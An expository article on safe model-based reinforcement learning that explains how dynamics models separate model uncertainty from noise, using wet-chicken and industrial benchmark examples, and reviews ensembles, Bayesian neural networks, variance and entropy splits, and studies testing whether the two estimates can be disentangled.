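# Risk-sensitive criteria that weigh model uncertainty and noise separately in safe model-based reinforcement learning

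## The decision problem and the two kinds of uncertainty

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning for making sequences of decisions in which each choice affects later choices and outcomes. A program, the agent, observes the *state* of its environment (such as a turbine's sensor readings), picks an *action* and incurs a *cost*. The environment then moves to a new state, usually with some randomness. A *policy* is a rule that assigns an action to each state, and the standard goal is to find a policy with the lowest expected total cost. Many authors instead maximise rewards, which are costs with the sign reversed.

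In model-based reinforcement learning, the agent first fits a *dynamics model*, a learned function that takes the current state and action and predicts a distribution over the next state. It then uses the model to search for a policy. Applying the model repeatedly produces a simulated trajectory, or *rollout*, and averaging the cost over many rollouts estimates what a policy would cost in reality. Testing policies this way is inexpensive and avoids damage to real equipment, such as a turbine. But a policy can still turn out badly because the model may be wrong, or because the world may be random even where the model is right. A *risk-sensitive criterion* is a rule for ranking policies by the spread of possible costs as well as their average. In *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning*, Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues (2018)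 proposed a criterion that weights these two sources of spread separately.

### Fixed data and model exploitation

An *online* agent acts in the real environment and learns from what happens, while a *batch* (or *offline*) agent learns only from a fixed set of recorded transitions. *Learning and Policy Search in Stochastic Dynamical Systems with Bayesian Neural Networks* (Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues, 2016) gives the industrial motive for the batch setting. The operator of a running gas turbine has plenty of logs but restricts experiments because they might damage the machine. Rigter (2022) explains the drawback in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning*. If an online agent's policy heads for a region it has misjudged, the agent will collect data there that correct the mistake, but a batch agent can't collect new data, so its mistake remains.

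The mistakes that remain are unlikely to be harmless, because a search for the lowest predicted cost finds both policies whose cost really is low and policies whose cost only looks low because the model is wrong about them. Researchers call this *model exploitation*. Frauenknecht, Subhasish and colleagues (2026) formalise it in *All Models are Wrong, Knowing Where is Useful* as over-estimated return (total reward). They bound how far the real return can fall below the predicted one, and the bound grows with the mismatch between model and environment and with the length of the rollouts.

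How avoidable is it? *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) defines two dynamics models as exploitable if some pair of policies exists that they rank in opposite orders. For finite sets of states and actions, the paper proves that a learned model and the true dynamics are always exploitable on any reasonably rich set of policies, unless the two rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same value. Restricting attention to near-optimal policies does not help. The theorem is weaker than it sounds, though, since the reversal may be tiny and the optimiser may never run into it. A graded version in the same paper is more useful. Take rewards between 0 and 1, and a model whose next-state probabilities are off by at most $\delta$ (in total variation distance, the largest gap between the two probabilities of any event). Then no pair of policies exists that the two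 models rank in opposite orders by more than $\varepsilon$ each, as long as the effective planning horizon is at most

$$H(\varepsilon,\delta)=\frac{(1+\varepsilon)+\sqrt{(1-\varepsilon)^2+4\varepsilon/\delta}}{2}.$$

For $\delta = 0.01$ and $\varepsilon = 1$, this gives 11 steps. If the horizon is 100 steps and the model is still off by one per cent at each step, the guarantee rules out only reversals larger than about 50, on a scale where total return runs from 0 to 100.

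Predicted and actual returns need not differ much. *Dream-MPC* (2026) describes a planner that re-optimises its actions at every step. On one simulated task, swinging up a two-link pendulum, its predicted and actual returns stayed close over three training seeds with ten test episodes each. The paper tentatively attributes this mainly to the short prediction horizon, with some help from the constant replanning. The result covers only one task, but it is consistent with the formula.

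*Model bias* is the gap between the cost a policy is predicted to incur in the model and the cost it incurs in the real system. Depeweg and colleagues measure it in their 2018 paper as

$$b(\pi)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\bigl(\mathbb{E}_{\text{true}}[c_t]-\mathbb{E}_{\text{model}}[c_t]\bigr)^2,$$

where $c_t$ is the cost at step $t$ and $T$ is the horizon. Because of the square, a policy that does better than predicted counts as biased too, so the term covers more than exploitation. Nobody can compute $b$ for a real plant, since it requires the true dynamics; in experiments a simulator stands in for the real system. (The phrase has a second meaning. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, use "model bias" for the error that remains because the class of models is too simple, however much data there is.)

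Depeweg and colleagues used the industrial benchmark, a public simulator with properties inspired by real industrial systems. Their batch of training data came from a controller meant to keep two of the three steering variables between 40 and 60 on a scale of 0 to 100, so most of the state space went unvisited. They then optimised a policy for expected cost alone over 100 steps. After about step 20, its real average cost diverged from the predicted one, and the policy ended with both high model bias and high real cost.

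### The canoeist and the waterfall

The *wet-chicken* problem, an old benchmark, shows both kinds of uncertainty on one small river. A canoeist's position is $(x, y)$, with $x$ measured across the river and $y$ along it, each from 0 to 5. A waterfall lies at $y = 5$. At each step his reward is minus his distance from the falls, so he wants to be as close to the edge as he can. If he goes over, he starts again at $(0,0)$. He chooses how hard to paddle in each direction, with $a_x$ and $a_y$ between −1 and 1, and Depeweg and colleagues give his next position along the river (before the boundaries apply) as

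$$\hat y = y + (a_y - 1) + v + s\,\tau,\qquad v = \tfrac{3x}{5},\quad s = 3.5 - v,$$

where $v$ is the drift, $s$ the strength of the turbulence and $\tau$ a random number drawn uniformly between −1 and 1. One bank is therefore still on average but very rough, and the other is smooth but fast.

Suppose he is at $y = 4$ on the rough bank ($x = 0$) and does not paddle. The drift there is 0 and the turbulence is 3.5, so $\hat y$ lands anywhere between −0.5 and 6.5, and he goes over the falls with probability 1.5/7, about 21%. Randomness of this kind, which would remain even if the true dynamics were known, is called *noise*, or *aleatoric uncertainty*.

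On the fast bank, at $x = 5$, the drift is 3 and the turbulence is only 0.5, so $\hat y$ lies between 5.5 and 6.5 and he goes over every time. The outcome is not random, but a learner who had seldom been there could not know he would go over. This uncertainty about which dynamics are the true ones is called *model uncertainty* or *epistemic uncertainty*.

A learned model of the river shows much the same pattern. Depeweg and colleagues trained a neural network on 7,500 transitions from random paddling and mapped its uncertainty. Data were scarcest on the fast bank far upstream, but model uncertainty was highest on the fast bank next to the falls. Model uncertainty depends on how hard the dynamics are to learn as well as on the amount of data. At the upstream end the boat only bumps against a boundary, while at the falls a small change in position determines whether it stays put or jumps back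 to the start, which takes more examples to learn.

Textbooks often distinguish model uncertainty from noise by saying that more data can reduce only the former. This is a fair rule of thumb, but whether more data helps depends on where it comes from. In a construction from Young (2026), *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, every training example comes from one place, where outcomes are fair coin flips, while a hidden switch fixes the outcome at a second place. More coin flips reveal nothing about the switch, though a single observation at the second place would settle it. The uncertainty is about the dynamics, yet more of the same data cannot reduce it. The industrial batch above is close to this case. Further logs from a controller that holds a variable between 40 and 60 would do little to show what happens at 90, so anyone limited to such logs has to treat that uncertainty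 as permanent.

Noise also depends on the model. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) notes that a richer model may explain what a simpler one treats as irreducible randomness by tracking additional variables. An unmeasured gust of wind on a boat, for example, is noise until someone fits a wind gauge. Researchers also disagree about how to measure model uncertainty. Kirchhof and colleagues imagine a learner who has narrowed a coin down to two hypotheses, always heads or always tails. The learner's model uncertainty is at its maximum if measured by how much the remaining hypotheses disagree, but close to zero if measured by how many remain. Model-based reinforcement learning mostly uses disagreement, which seems right because a planner should account for cases where the remaining models predict opposite outcomes.

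### Putting risk into the objective

The ordinary risk-sensitive objective adds a penalty for spread to the expected cost. With $C=\sum_t c_t$ for the total cost of a rollout and $\sigma(C)$ for its standard deviation across rollouts, the agent minimises

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}[C]+w\,\sigma(C).$$

A positive weight $w$ (usually written $\beta$ in the literature) makes the agent avoid risk, a negative weight makes it seek risk, and $w=0$ leaves only the expected cost. The standard deviation here combines model uncertainty and noise, although its square, the variance, splits into a part for each.

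Spread is a crude measure of risk. García and Fernández (2015), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning*, object that variance penalises unexpectedly good outcomes as heavily as bad ones and can understate rare disasters. They also describe a grid world in which a policy that heads straight for the error states has no more variance than one that heads straight for the goal. Expected return would still distinguish the two policies, but the variance term would not help. Rigter raises a more basic problem with penalising variance: lowering the cost of every possible outcome can make the score worse. The same problem arises with the standard deviation. With a weight of $w=2$ on the standard deviation, a certain cost of 10 scores 10, while an even chance of costing 0 or 8 scores $4+2\times4=12$. The agent therefore picks the certain cost of 10, even though the gamble can never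 cost more than 8.

*Conditional value at risk*, or *CVaR*, avoids this. It is the average outcome over a chosen worst fraction of cases, such as the worst 10%. At a fraction of one half, the gamble above has a CVaR of 8 and the certain cost has a CVaR of 10, so the gamble ranks as better, as it should. In problems with several steps, CVaR can be applied to whole trajectories or afresh at each step. Rigter uses a two-step example with four equally likely endings, where the two worst cost 2 and 4. The CVaR of the worst half is 3 over whole trajectories. It is 4 when applied at each step, because this version always assumes the worse half of what can happen next. The step-by-step version is easier to optimise, but its pessimism compounds with each step.

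All of these approaches make an agent safer by changing what it optimises. García and Fernández divide safe reinforcement learning into methods that change the objective and methods that keep the objective but change how the agent explores. The first category includes worst-case objectives, weighted sums of return and risk, and constraints such as a ceiling on variance. In the second, a designer may give the agent prior knowledge at the start, derive a policy from demonstrations, let a teacher step in, or guide exploration with a measure of risk. García and Fernández acknowledge that the categories overlap, because an agent with a different objective will also explore differently. But most of the objective-changing methods they reviewed aimed for a safe policy at the end of training and did not try to make the training safe. A helicopter controller with a well-chosen objective can still crash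 many times during training before its risk estimates become useful. In the batch setting the agent does not explore, so safety depends mostly on the objective.

The survey already separates "inherent" uncertainty (noise) from "parameter" uncertainty (model uncertainty), but only within worst-case methods. One group of these methods guards against the worst trajectory, and another guards against the worst plausible model.

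### Why a designer might treat them differently

Suppose two policies have the same predicted average cost and the same standard deviation. For one, the standard deviation comes from rough water. For the other, it comes from the model having hardly any data where the policy goes. The ordinary objective scores the two policies the same, although a designer should probably distinguish between them.

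If the spread comes from noise and the model is otherwise sound, the predicted average is still right. Good and bad luck cancel over many runs, as Rigter notes, so an operator who cares about a year's output can largely ignore the noise. Model error does not cancel, because the same true dynamics apply in every run. If the model is wrong about them, the predicted average is wrong too, and since the optimiser chose the policy for its low predicted cost, the true cost is more likely to be higher than predicted than lower. Frauenknecht and colleagues treat model uncertainty as an indicator of where a model departs from reality, provided the model is flexible enough to fit the real dynamics.

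The two kinds of uncertainty also call for different responses. An agent that can gather data has a reason to visit places where its model is uncertain, but noise alone gives it no such reason. An agent with a fixed batch of data can only avoid the places where its model is uncertain. This keeps its behavior close to that of whoever collected the data, and it may miss real improvements as a result.

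Noise still matters. Rigter's example is a medical treatment that works best for most patients but harms a few. Each patient goes through it once, so a good average across other people is little comfort to someone it harms. But penalizing noise can push a policy into worse states. On the canoeist's river, the water is calmest along the fast bank, where he drifts between 0.5 and 1.5 units closer to the falls at every step even when he paddles upstream as hard as he can.

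## Fitting a dynamics model and splitting its predictive variance

To weigh model uncertainty and noise separately, a designer needs a dynamics model that keeps them apart. An ordinary neural network expresses neither: given a state and an action, it outputs one predicted next state. Most of the work described here extends it in one of two ways. A *probabilistic ensemble* consists of several networks that each predict a mean and a variance. A *Bayesian neural network with latent inputs*, the model behind the criterion of Depeweg and colleagues, has a probability distribution over its weights and takes a random number as an extra input. (From here on, $x$ stands for the network's input, state and action together, and $y$ for the outcome it predicts. They are no longer positions on the river.)

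### Probabilistic ensembles

A network can express noise if it has two outputs, a mean $\mu(x)$ and a variance $\sigma^2(x)$. Researchers call the second output a *variance head*. Training adjusts the weights to make the recorded outcomes as probable as possible under a normal distribution with that mean and variance, which means minimising

$$L=\frac12\sum_n\left[\log\sigma^2(x_n)+\frac{(y_n-\mu(x_n))^2}{\sigma^2(x_n)}\right].$$

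The second term penalises errors, but less where the predicted variance is large. The first term increases with the variance, which keeps the network from predicting a large variance everywhere. *Gaussian Neural Networks* (2026) points out that the loss reduces to ordinary squared error when the variance is fixed at 1. If the typical error at some input is 3, the loss there is lowest at $\sigma^2=9$, so the variance head learns the square of the typical error.

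A single network of this kind has only one set of weights and so provides no estimate of model uncertainty, which is why the designer trains an ensemble of several. Depeweg (2019), in *Modeling Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty with Bayesian Neural Networks and Latent Variables*, describes two ways to make the members differ: start each from different random weights, and train each on a different resample of the data. The members should end up with similar predictions where data are plentiful, but they may disagree where data are scarce. The ensemble's prediction is the equally weighted mixture of the members' normal distributions.

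*Fully Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a typical procedure, training an ensemble of randomly initialized networks in parallel on the sum of their losses. Each network outputs the logarithm of the variance, which keeps the variance positive. Training also fits upper and lower limits on the log-variance, shared across the ensemble, and a soft clamp keeps each network's log-variance between them to prevent extremely small or large variances.

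Ensembles have a loose theoretical basis. Each member is a separate best guess, and Depeweg sees no obvious justification for treating the members as draws from the *posterior*, the distribution over weights that Bayes' rule gives after seeing the data. Strictly, disagreement measures how much the outcome varies between training runs. Members with the same architecture and nearly the same data may extrapolate in the same wrong way, so disagreement can be low where the error is high. Ensembles still do well in practice. In *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, a survey mostly about classification, Gillis and Trappenberg (2026) treat ensembles of fully separate networks as the gold standard for quality, though they take a lot of computation.

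### Bayesian networks with latent inputs

A normal distribution can describe noise poorly. Suppose the canoeist is 4 units across the river and 3.6 along it, and does not paddle. The drift there is 2.4 and the turbulence 1.1, so his next position, before the boundaries apply, lies between 3.9 and 6.1. Half the time he goes over the falls and restarts at 0; otherwise he lands between 3.9 and 5. The best-fitting normal distribution has a mean and standard deviation of about 2.2, so it is centred where he never lands.

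The network with latent inputs can represent both branches. Its equation is

$$y=f(x,z;W)+\varepsilon,\qquad z\sim\mathcal N(0,\gamma),\quad \varepsilon\sim\mathcal N(0,\Sigma),$$

where $W$ is the set of weights, $z$ is the random (or *latent*) input and $\varepsilon$ is a little extra normal noise. Since $z$ passes through the whole network, it can have almost any effect on the outcome. Positive values might send the boat over the falls, for example, and negative ones leave it near the edge. Model uncertainty is the spread of plausible $W$; noise is the randomness of $z$ and $\varepsilon$.

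Fitting starts from a prior that makes small weights more likely. Bayes' rule then gives a joint posterior over the weights and the value of $z$ behind each recorded transition. Transitions in which the boat went over should get different values of $z$ from the rest, so the weights only have to describe where the boat ends up in each case. Computing this posterior exactly is infeasible, so Depeweg approximates it with an independent normal distribution for every weight and every $z$, and adjusts their means and variances to bring the approximation close to the true posterior. To predict a new transition, the program draws a set of weights from the approximate posterior and a $z$ from its prior, because there is no data yet on that transition's $z$. It then computes the outcome and repeats the process with new draws.

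Depeweg starts training with the weight variances and the output noise near zero, so that the network learns the average relationship before the uncertainty and noise. He also recommends large training batches, because the $z$ values of thousands of separate examples have to become consistent with one another. Memory use grows with the dataset because each example has its own $z$. A second network that computes the distribution of $z$ from the example avoids this, but introduces another source of approximation error.

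*Evidential networks* are an alternative that takes less computation, since they estimate both kinds of uncertainty in a single pass through one network. For each input, the network outputs the parameters of a distribution over possible means and variances, and short formulas convert these parameters into a noise variance and an epistemic variance. Fishkov, Kotelevskii and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Regression using Proper Scoring Rules*, cite work that questions how reliable the epistemic estimate is. Yi and Bessa (2026), in *Cooperative Variance Estimation and Bayesian Neural Networks*, found that an evidential network did considerably worse than ensembles and Bayesian neural networks at predicting how simulated materials deform.

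### Splitting the variance

Both model classes provide a set of candidate models, each with its own distribution over outcomes, and the same identity splits the variance of either. It is the *law of total variance*:

$$\operatorname{Var}(y\mid x)=\underbrace{\operatorname{Var}_W\bigl(\mathbb E[y\mid x,W]\bigr)}_{\text{epistemic}}+\underbrace{\mathbb E_W\bigl[\operatorname{Var}(y\mid x,W)\bigr]}_{\text{aleatoric}}.$$

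The epistemic part of the predictive variance is the variance of the candidate models' means, and the aleatoric part is the average of their variances. For an ensemble of $M$ members, where member $i$ predicts mean $\mu_i$ and variance $\sigma_i^2$ and the average of the means is $\bar\mu$, these parts are $\frac1M\sum_i(\mu_i-\bar\mu)^2$ and $\frac1M\sum_i\sigma_i^2$.

Take four equally weighted members with means 0, 0, 2, 2 and variances 0.5, 0.5, 1.5, 1.5. The overall mean is 1 and every member's mean is 1 away from it, so the epistemic part is 1. The variances average 1, so the aleatoric part is also 1, and the total is 2. Four members that all predict a mean of 1 and a variance of 2 have the same total, but all of it is aleatoric. (The sum is exact only if the variance of the means uses division by $M$. Many software packages divide by $M-1$ by default, which here would give an epistemic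 part of 1.33.)

The Bayesian neural network with latent inputs has no formula for its mean and variance, so Depeweg and colleagues estimate the split by nested sampling. They draw many sets of weights and, for each set, many values of $z$. The variance of the group averages estimates the epistemic part, and the average variance within groups estimates the aleatoric part. The epistemic estimate is biased slightly upward because an average over $N$ draws still varies by chance, which adds $1/N$ of the noise variance. On the industrial benchmark they used 25 draws per set of weights, which adds 4% of the noise variance. This is harmless in most places, but it doubles the epistemic estimate where the noise variance is 25 times the epistemic variance. Ensembles with variance heads avoid the problem for a single step, since each member outputs its mean and variance directly.

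### Splitting the entropy

Depeweg and colleagues also give a version based on *entropy*, the average of $-\log p(y)$, which measures how spread out a distribution is whatever its shape:

$$\underbrace{H[y\mid x]}_{\text{total}}=\underbrace{\mathbb E_W\bigl[H[y\mid x,W]\bigr]}_{\text{aleatoric}}+\underbrace{I(y;W)}_{\text{epistemic}}.$$

The epistemic part $I(y;W)$ is the *mutual information* between outcome and weights, or how much we expect to learn from the outcome about which candidate model is right. It is zero only if all candidates predict the same distribution, whereas the variance version is zero whenever they predict the same mean.

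The difference appears when ensemble members agree on the mean but not on the variance. All three ensembles in the table have a total variance of 2, and mutual information is in nats (units based on the natural logarithm).

| Ensemble | Means | Variances | Epistemic variance | Aleatoric variance | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different means | 0, 0, 2, 2 | 0.5, 0.5, 1.5, 1.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.36 |
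| Identical members | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 2, 2, 2, 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Same mean, different variances | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0.4, 0.4, 3.6, 3.6 | 0 | 2 | 0.19 |

With two equally large groups of models, mutual information can't exceed $\log 2\approx0.69$, so 0.19 is substantial. The variance version counts this disagreement entirely as noise, which can matter to a planner. If a waterfall lies one unit beyond the mean, the two low-variance models put the chance of going over at about 6% and the other two at about 30%. The models therefore disagree about the danger despite agreeing on the average position. More generally, two models can agree on both mean and variance and still put the likely outcomes in different places, as Guilhoto, Kaushal and Perdikaris (2026) point out in *A Mutual Information Lower Bound for Multimodal Regression Active Learning*.

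Mutual information shrinks as noise grows, however, so it isn't always the better measure. Suppose half the members predict a mean of 0 and half a mean of 2. If every member's noise variance is 1, the mutual information is about 0.34 nats. If the noise variance is 100, it falls to about 0.005, because a single outcome then reveals almost nothing about which half is right. The epistemic variance is 1 in both cases. Fishkov and colleagues saw the same pattern when they raised all the predicted variances by a constant. The logarithmic measures of model uncertainty fell, while the squared-error ones, which depend only on the means, did not change, which they consider the more desirable behaviour. The drop makes sense for choosing what to measure next, but the variance is more suitable for judging how far off a predicted average cost may be, because noise does not reduce that error.

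Mutual information is also harder to compute, because the entropy of a mixture of normal distributions has no closed formula. Depeweg and colleagues estimate it from the distances between neighbouring samples, using 500 draws of the weights and 500 of $z$, and warn that entropy is difficult to estimate in high dimensions. Guilhoto and colleagues derive a lower bound that can be computed directly. The bound is loose. For the three ensembles in the table it gives 0.24, −0.15 and −0.07, although mutual information is never negative. It still ranks them correctly, which is enough for choosing data. Fishkov and colleagues offer a closed-form alternative that averages, over all pairs of ensemble members, how badly one member's distribution fits outcomes drawn from the other's. This gives 1.5, 0 and 0.89, the same order with larger values.

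Guilhoto and colleagues prove that mutual information falls to zero as data accumulate, provided that the model can represent the true process and its parameters converge to the right values. Neither condition is safe to assume with a fixed batch that leaves most of the state space unvisited. *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) also objects that mutual information in classification fails to reach its maximum under complete ignorance. Bülte, Sale and colleagues (2026) propose axioms for judging entropy-based and variance-based measures for continuous outcomes in *An Axiomatic Assessment of Entropy- and Variance-based Uncertainty Quantification in Regression*.

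### Choosing data by the epistemic part

If the epistemic part measures what more data could resolve, it should be a good guide to which data to collect. Depeweg and colleagues tested this with *active learning*, in which the program picks its own training examples. They started with an existing dataset for each of three problems. In every round, the program drew 50 random candidate inputs, added five of them with their outcomes to the training set and retrained from scratch. After 150 rounds, they measured the log-likelihood of separate test data, where higher is better. They repeated the procedure five times. One version picked inputs by mutual information, another picked them by total entropy, and a third used a Gaussian process, an older probabilistic regression method that assumes normally distributed noise of constant size.

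| Problem | Chosen by epistemic part | Chosen by total uncertainty | Gaussian process |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise of varying size | −1.79 ± 0.03 | −1.92 ± 0.03 | −2.09 ± 0.02 |
| Two-branched noise | −2.04 ± 0.01 | −2.06 ± 0.02 | −2.86 ± 0.01 |
| Wet-chicken | 1.18 ± 0.16 | 0.57 ± 0.20 | −3.22 ± 0.03 |

On the wet-chicken river, the gap of 0.61 means that the model trained on epistemically chosen data gave the test outcomes a probability density about 1.8 times as high, on geometric average. The choice of only 750 transitions, added to the original 7,500, made this difference. Choosing data by total uncertainty works poorly here because it sends the boat to the rough bank, where outcomes stay unpredictable however often it goes there.

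Splitting the variance helps when noise and scarcity of data occur in different places. In the problem with noise of varying size, the outcome follows a sine curve, and the 750 starting inputs cluster in three places. The epistemic part is high in the gaps between the clusters, but the total variance does not distinguish these gaps from other regions. In the two-branched problem, the outcome follows either a sine or a cosine curve with equal probability, and data thin out towards the right. Both measures rise towards the right there, so selecting by either one gives much the same inputs and nearly equal results.

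The experiment didn't include random input selection, so it doesn't show how much either rule improves on it. The Gaussian process differs in the model as well as the selection rule, and its low scores probably reflect mainly its inability to represent the noise. Fishkov and colleagues included random selection in a broader test with ensembles, averaging each rule's rank over several datasets and five seeds (lower is better). Random selection had an average rank of 20.5. The logarithmic measures did better, with 13.9 for the epistemic one and 15.7 for the total. Among the variance-based measures, the epistemic part had no advantage, with 17.5 against 16.9 for the total and a spread of 4 or 5 on each. Depeweg and colleagues' active-learning tests used the entropy version, but their risk criterion uses the variance version, so the success on wet-chicken supports the criterion only indirectly.

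### How the inference method changes the split

The total uncertainty has to match the scatter in the data, but the data constrain its division into model uncertainty and noise much less. In a network with a latent input $z$, a surprising outcome could mean that the weights are still uncertain or that $z$ took an unusual value. The division between these two explanations depends partly on how the program approximates the posterior.

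Depeweg and colleagues use a family of methods that minimise an *α-divergence*, a measure of the mismatch between the true posterior $p$ and the approximation $q$:

$$D_\alpha[p\,\|\,q]=\frac{1}{\alpha(1-\alpha)}\left(1-\int p^{\alpha}q^{1-\alpha}\right).$$

In practice they minimise many local versions of it, one for each data point. As α approaches 0, the method becomes *variational Bayes*, the most common way to fit a Bayesian neural network. Variational Bayes penalises $q$ heavily for covering weights that the posterior rules out and only lightly for missing weights that the posterior allows, so $q$ tends to be too narrow. At α = 1 the penalties are reversed, so $q$ tends to be broad.

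To find out which value of α gives the right split, they compared the results with *Hamiltonian Monte Carlo*, a slow but gold-standard method that draws samples from the posterior itself. They discarded the first 500,000 samples and kept every tenth of the next 200,000. On the two toy problems (noise of varying size and two-branched noise), α = 1 produced a split similar to that of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, while α = 0.5 produced a less similar one. As α approached 0, the fit relied more and more on $z$, and the epistemic part vanished.

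This is a serious problem for safety. If a designer had fitted the same network to the same data with variational Bayes, a penalty on epistemic risk would have been close to zero, and a policy could have moved far from the data without a larger penalty. The comparison covers only two problems with one-dimensional inputs and networks of 40 hidden units, and nobody could run Hamiltonian Monte Carlo for that long on a large dynamics model. Still, the failure probably isn't limited to small problems. Gillis and Trappenberg cite larger studies in which approximations that need less computation often differed substantially from Hamiltonian Monte Carlo.

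Variational Bayes may do better when it doesn't have to learn the noise and the weights together. Yi and Bessa applied a variational method to networks with variance heads on eight standard regression datasets. When the method learned both together, the results were very poor, with an average test log-likelihood of −174 on a yacht dataset. When they estimated the noise first and held it fixed, that figure rose to −1.8, and the method improved on all eight datasets. These scores measure the total prediction, so they don't prove that the variance was split correctly between noise and model uncertainty.

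### How training changes the variance heads

Ensembles don't require choosing α, but the accuracy of their noise estimate depends on their variance heads, which can overestimate or underestimate the noise when trained by likelihood.

Training with this loss can make the predicted variance far too small, as *Deep Heteroskedastic Regression* (Jordahn, Harrison and colleagues, 2026) explains. A large network can fit its training outcomes perfectly, including their noise. Once the errors are zero, only the $\log\sigma^2$ term remains in the loss. That term keeps falling as the variance shrinks, and it falls faster as the variance approaches zero, so the network learns to predict almost no noise.

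The loss can also make the predicted variance too large, because it divides the correction to the mean by $\sigma^2$. If the mean is off by 3, the correction has size 3 when the predicted variance is 1, but only 1/3 when the variance has already risen to 9. *Amplitude Uncertainties Everywhere All at Once* (2025) notes that a network can therefore end up with a high variance instead of an accurate mean. A planner would treat this model error as noise.

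Researchers disagree about how common the second fault is. Yi and Bessa saw it in their experiments and say that combining such networks into an ensemble does not fix it. Jordahn and colleagues mostly did not see it, and found that many existing methods work well if training continues until the mean has converged and the designer then rescales the variance on *held-out* data, which the network has not trained on. The length of training may explain part of the disagreement.

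Several remedies exist:

- Limits on the variance. *Functional Distribution Networks (FDN)* (2025) suggests clipping the log-variance or adding gentle weight decay. The soft clamps in dynamics ensembles do a similar job. They prevent extreme values, but a collapsed variance that rests on its lower limit is still not an estimate of the noise.
- Changes to the loss. One popular version, β-NLL, multiplies each example's loss by a power of its predicted variance, which restores the correction to the mean but adds a setting to tune. Another rewrites the loss in different parameters, which steadies training but can cost accuracy where there is no noise, according to *Amplitude Uncertainties Everywhere All at Once*.
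- Separate training. Jordahn and colleagues first train a network for the mean alone, then fit a simple variance head to its inner layers on held-out data. For one molecular energy this gave a test loss of −3.46, against −2.98 for the best jointly trained network (lower is better). For another property, polarisability, joint training won.

Yi and Bessa go furthest with separate training. They fit the mean first, then a second network that predicts the squared residuals, and finally a Bayesian network or an ensemble with the noise held fixed. For ensembles, this beat joint training on five of the eight standard datasets. On the simulated materials, where the true noise is known, jointly trained models overestimated the noise and also inflated their epistemic uncertainty. With 50 training sequences, training the second network with the loss they designed for squared residuals, rather than β-NLL,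 roughly halved the error in the noise estimate.

Separate training does not fully split noise from model error. A variance head fitted to squared errors on held-out data estimates the sum of the noise variance and the squared error of the predicted mean. Yi and Bessa assume that the error of the mean disappears as data accumulate. Where data are scarce, this error remains and inflates the noise estimate, and these are the places where the distinction matters most for planning. The ensemble's disagreement also reflects the error, so it is counted twice. This may be one reason why the estimates of noise and model uncertainty often rank inputs almost identically in benchmarks that Guilhoto and colleagues cite.

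## Testing whether the two estimates measure different things

A criterion can put a weight $w_E$ on the epistemic part of the predicted variance and a weight $w_A$ on the noise part. If the two parts always rise and fall together, separate weights don't help, because the criterion behaves like an ordinary penalty on total uncertainty whatever their values. Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024), in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, found that the two estimates came close to moving together in image classifiers, so a designer has reason to test a dynamics model's split before relying on it.

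### Correlating the two estimates

Mucsányi and colleagues applied the entropy split to twelve methods, including ensembles and approximate Bayesian networks, and compared how the two parts rank test images. A rank correlation of 1 means the two rankings are identical. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the correlations ranged from 0.78 to 0.99. On the smaller CIFAR-10, eleven of the twelve methods had correlations of at least 0.93.

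Some correlation between the two estimates is unavoidable. ImageNet contains relatively few ambiguous images, so a good model should have high estimates of both model uncertainty and noise for them. The benchmark uses disagreement among human labellers as the true noise and estimates the unavoidable correlation at 0.45 at most. It also pairs an ordinary classifier's uncertainty with a separate detector that measures how far an image lies from the training data, and these two estimates have a correlation of only 0.15.

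De Jong, Sburlea and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Orthogonality as the Blind-Spot of Uncertainty Disentanglement*, object that correlation is the wrong test, because accurate estimates have to correlate if noise and model uncertainty occur together in a dataset. That is true, but the data account for a correlation of only 0.45, and the estimates' correlation was 0.78. Their stronger objection is that the ImageNet models in the benchmark started from a pretrained network. When they fine-tuned a three-member ensemble from one set of pretrained weights, the members barely disagreed, and the two estimates were much more entangled than in an ensemble trained from scratch. Dynamics ensembles usually start from random weights, so the ImageNet result may not apply to them.

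The comparison is cleaner when the true correlation is known. Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues (2026), in *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*, kept the inputs of 13 real datasets but generated the outcomes from a known distribution over functions plus known noise, so that Bayes' rule gives the correct posterior. Over 312 such regression tasks, the true noise variance and the true posterior variance had a rank correlation of 0.42. The two estimates from an ensemble of neural networks had a correlation of 0.36, so they were no more correlated than the true variances. The correlation was 0.57 for an evidential network and 1.00 for one boosted-tree method.

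So the very high correlations from classification don't carry over to regression ensembles with variance heads, the type used for most dynamics models. One reason may be that a classifier's epistemic and noise parts both come from the same class probabilities, whereas a variance head is a separate output. Entropy over a fixed set of classes, unlike variance, also has a maximum, and if the noise part reaches it, the epistemic part must be zero.

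A reasonable correlation doesn't make the estimates accurate. Across the 17 methods that Wizgall and colleagues tested, the epistemic estimate's rank correlation with its true value ranged from 0.16 to 0.69, and the noise estimate's from 0.42 to 0.86. With the boosted-tree method, a designer could trade $w_E$ against $w_A$ with little effect on which actions look risky. With the neural ensemble, the two weights have different effects, though not necessarily the intended ones.

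### Adding data and adding noise

A more direct test is to change one kind of uncertainty and check how both estimates respond. De Jong and colleagues retrained classifiers on between 1% and 100% of the data, with more passes over the smaller sets to avoid undertraining. As data are added, model uncertainty should shrink and the noise estimate should stay level. They then replaced between 0% and 100% of the training labels at random, in steps of 10%. This should raise the noise estimate but leave model uncertainty level.

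It is essential to watch both estimates each time. Total uncertainty falls with more data and rises with more noise, so a designer who checked only the expected change would accept an estimator that separates nothing. The paper combines the four checks into one score,

$$\tfrac14\bigl(|\rho(u_a,U_a)-1|+|\rho(u_e,U_e)-1|+|\rho(u_a,U_e)|+|\rho(u_e,U_a)|\bigr),$$

where $u_a$ and $u_e$ are the noise and epistemic estimates, $\rho$ is correlation, and $U_a$ and $U_e$ are the true uncertainties. Nobody can observe the true values, so the classifier's error rate in each experiment stands in for them. A perfect split scores 0. Using total uncertainty for both estimates would score about 0.5, so the average of 0.43 for ensembles with the entropy split, over four datasets, is not impressive. The best method averaged 0.36.

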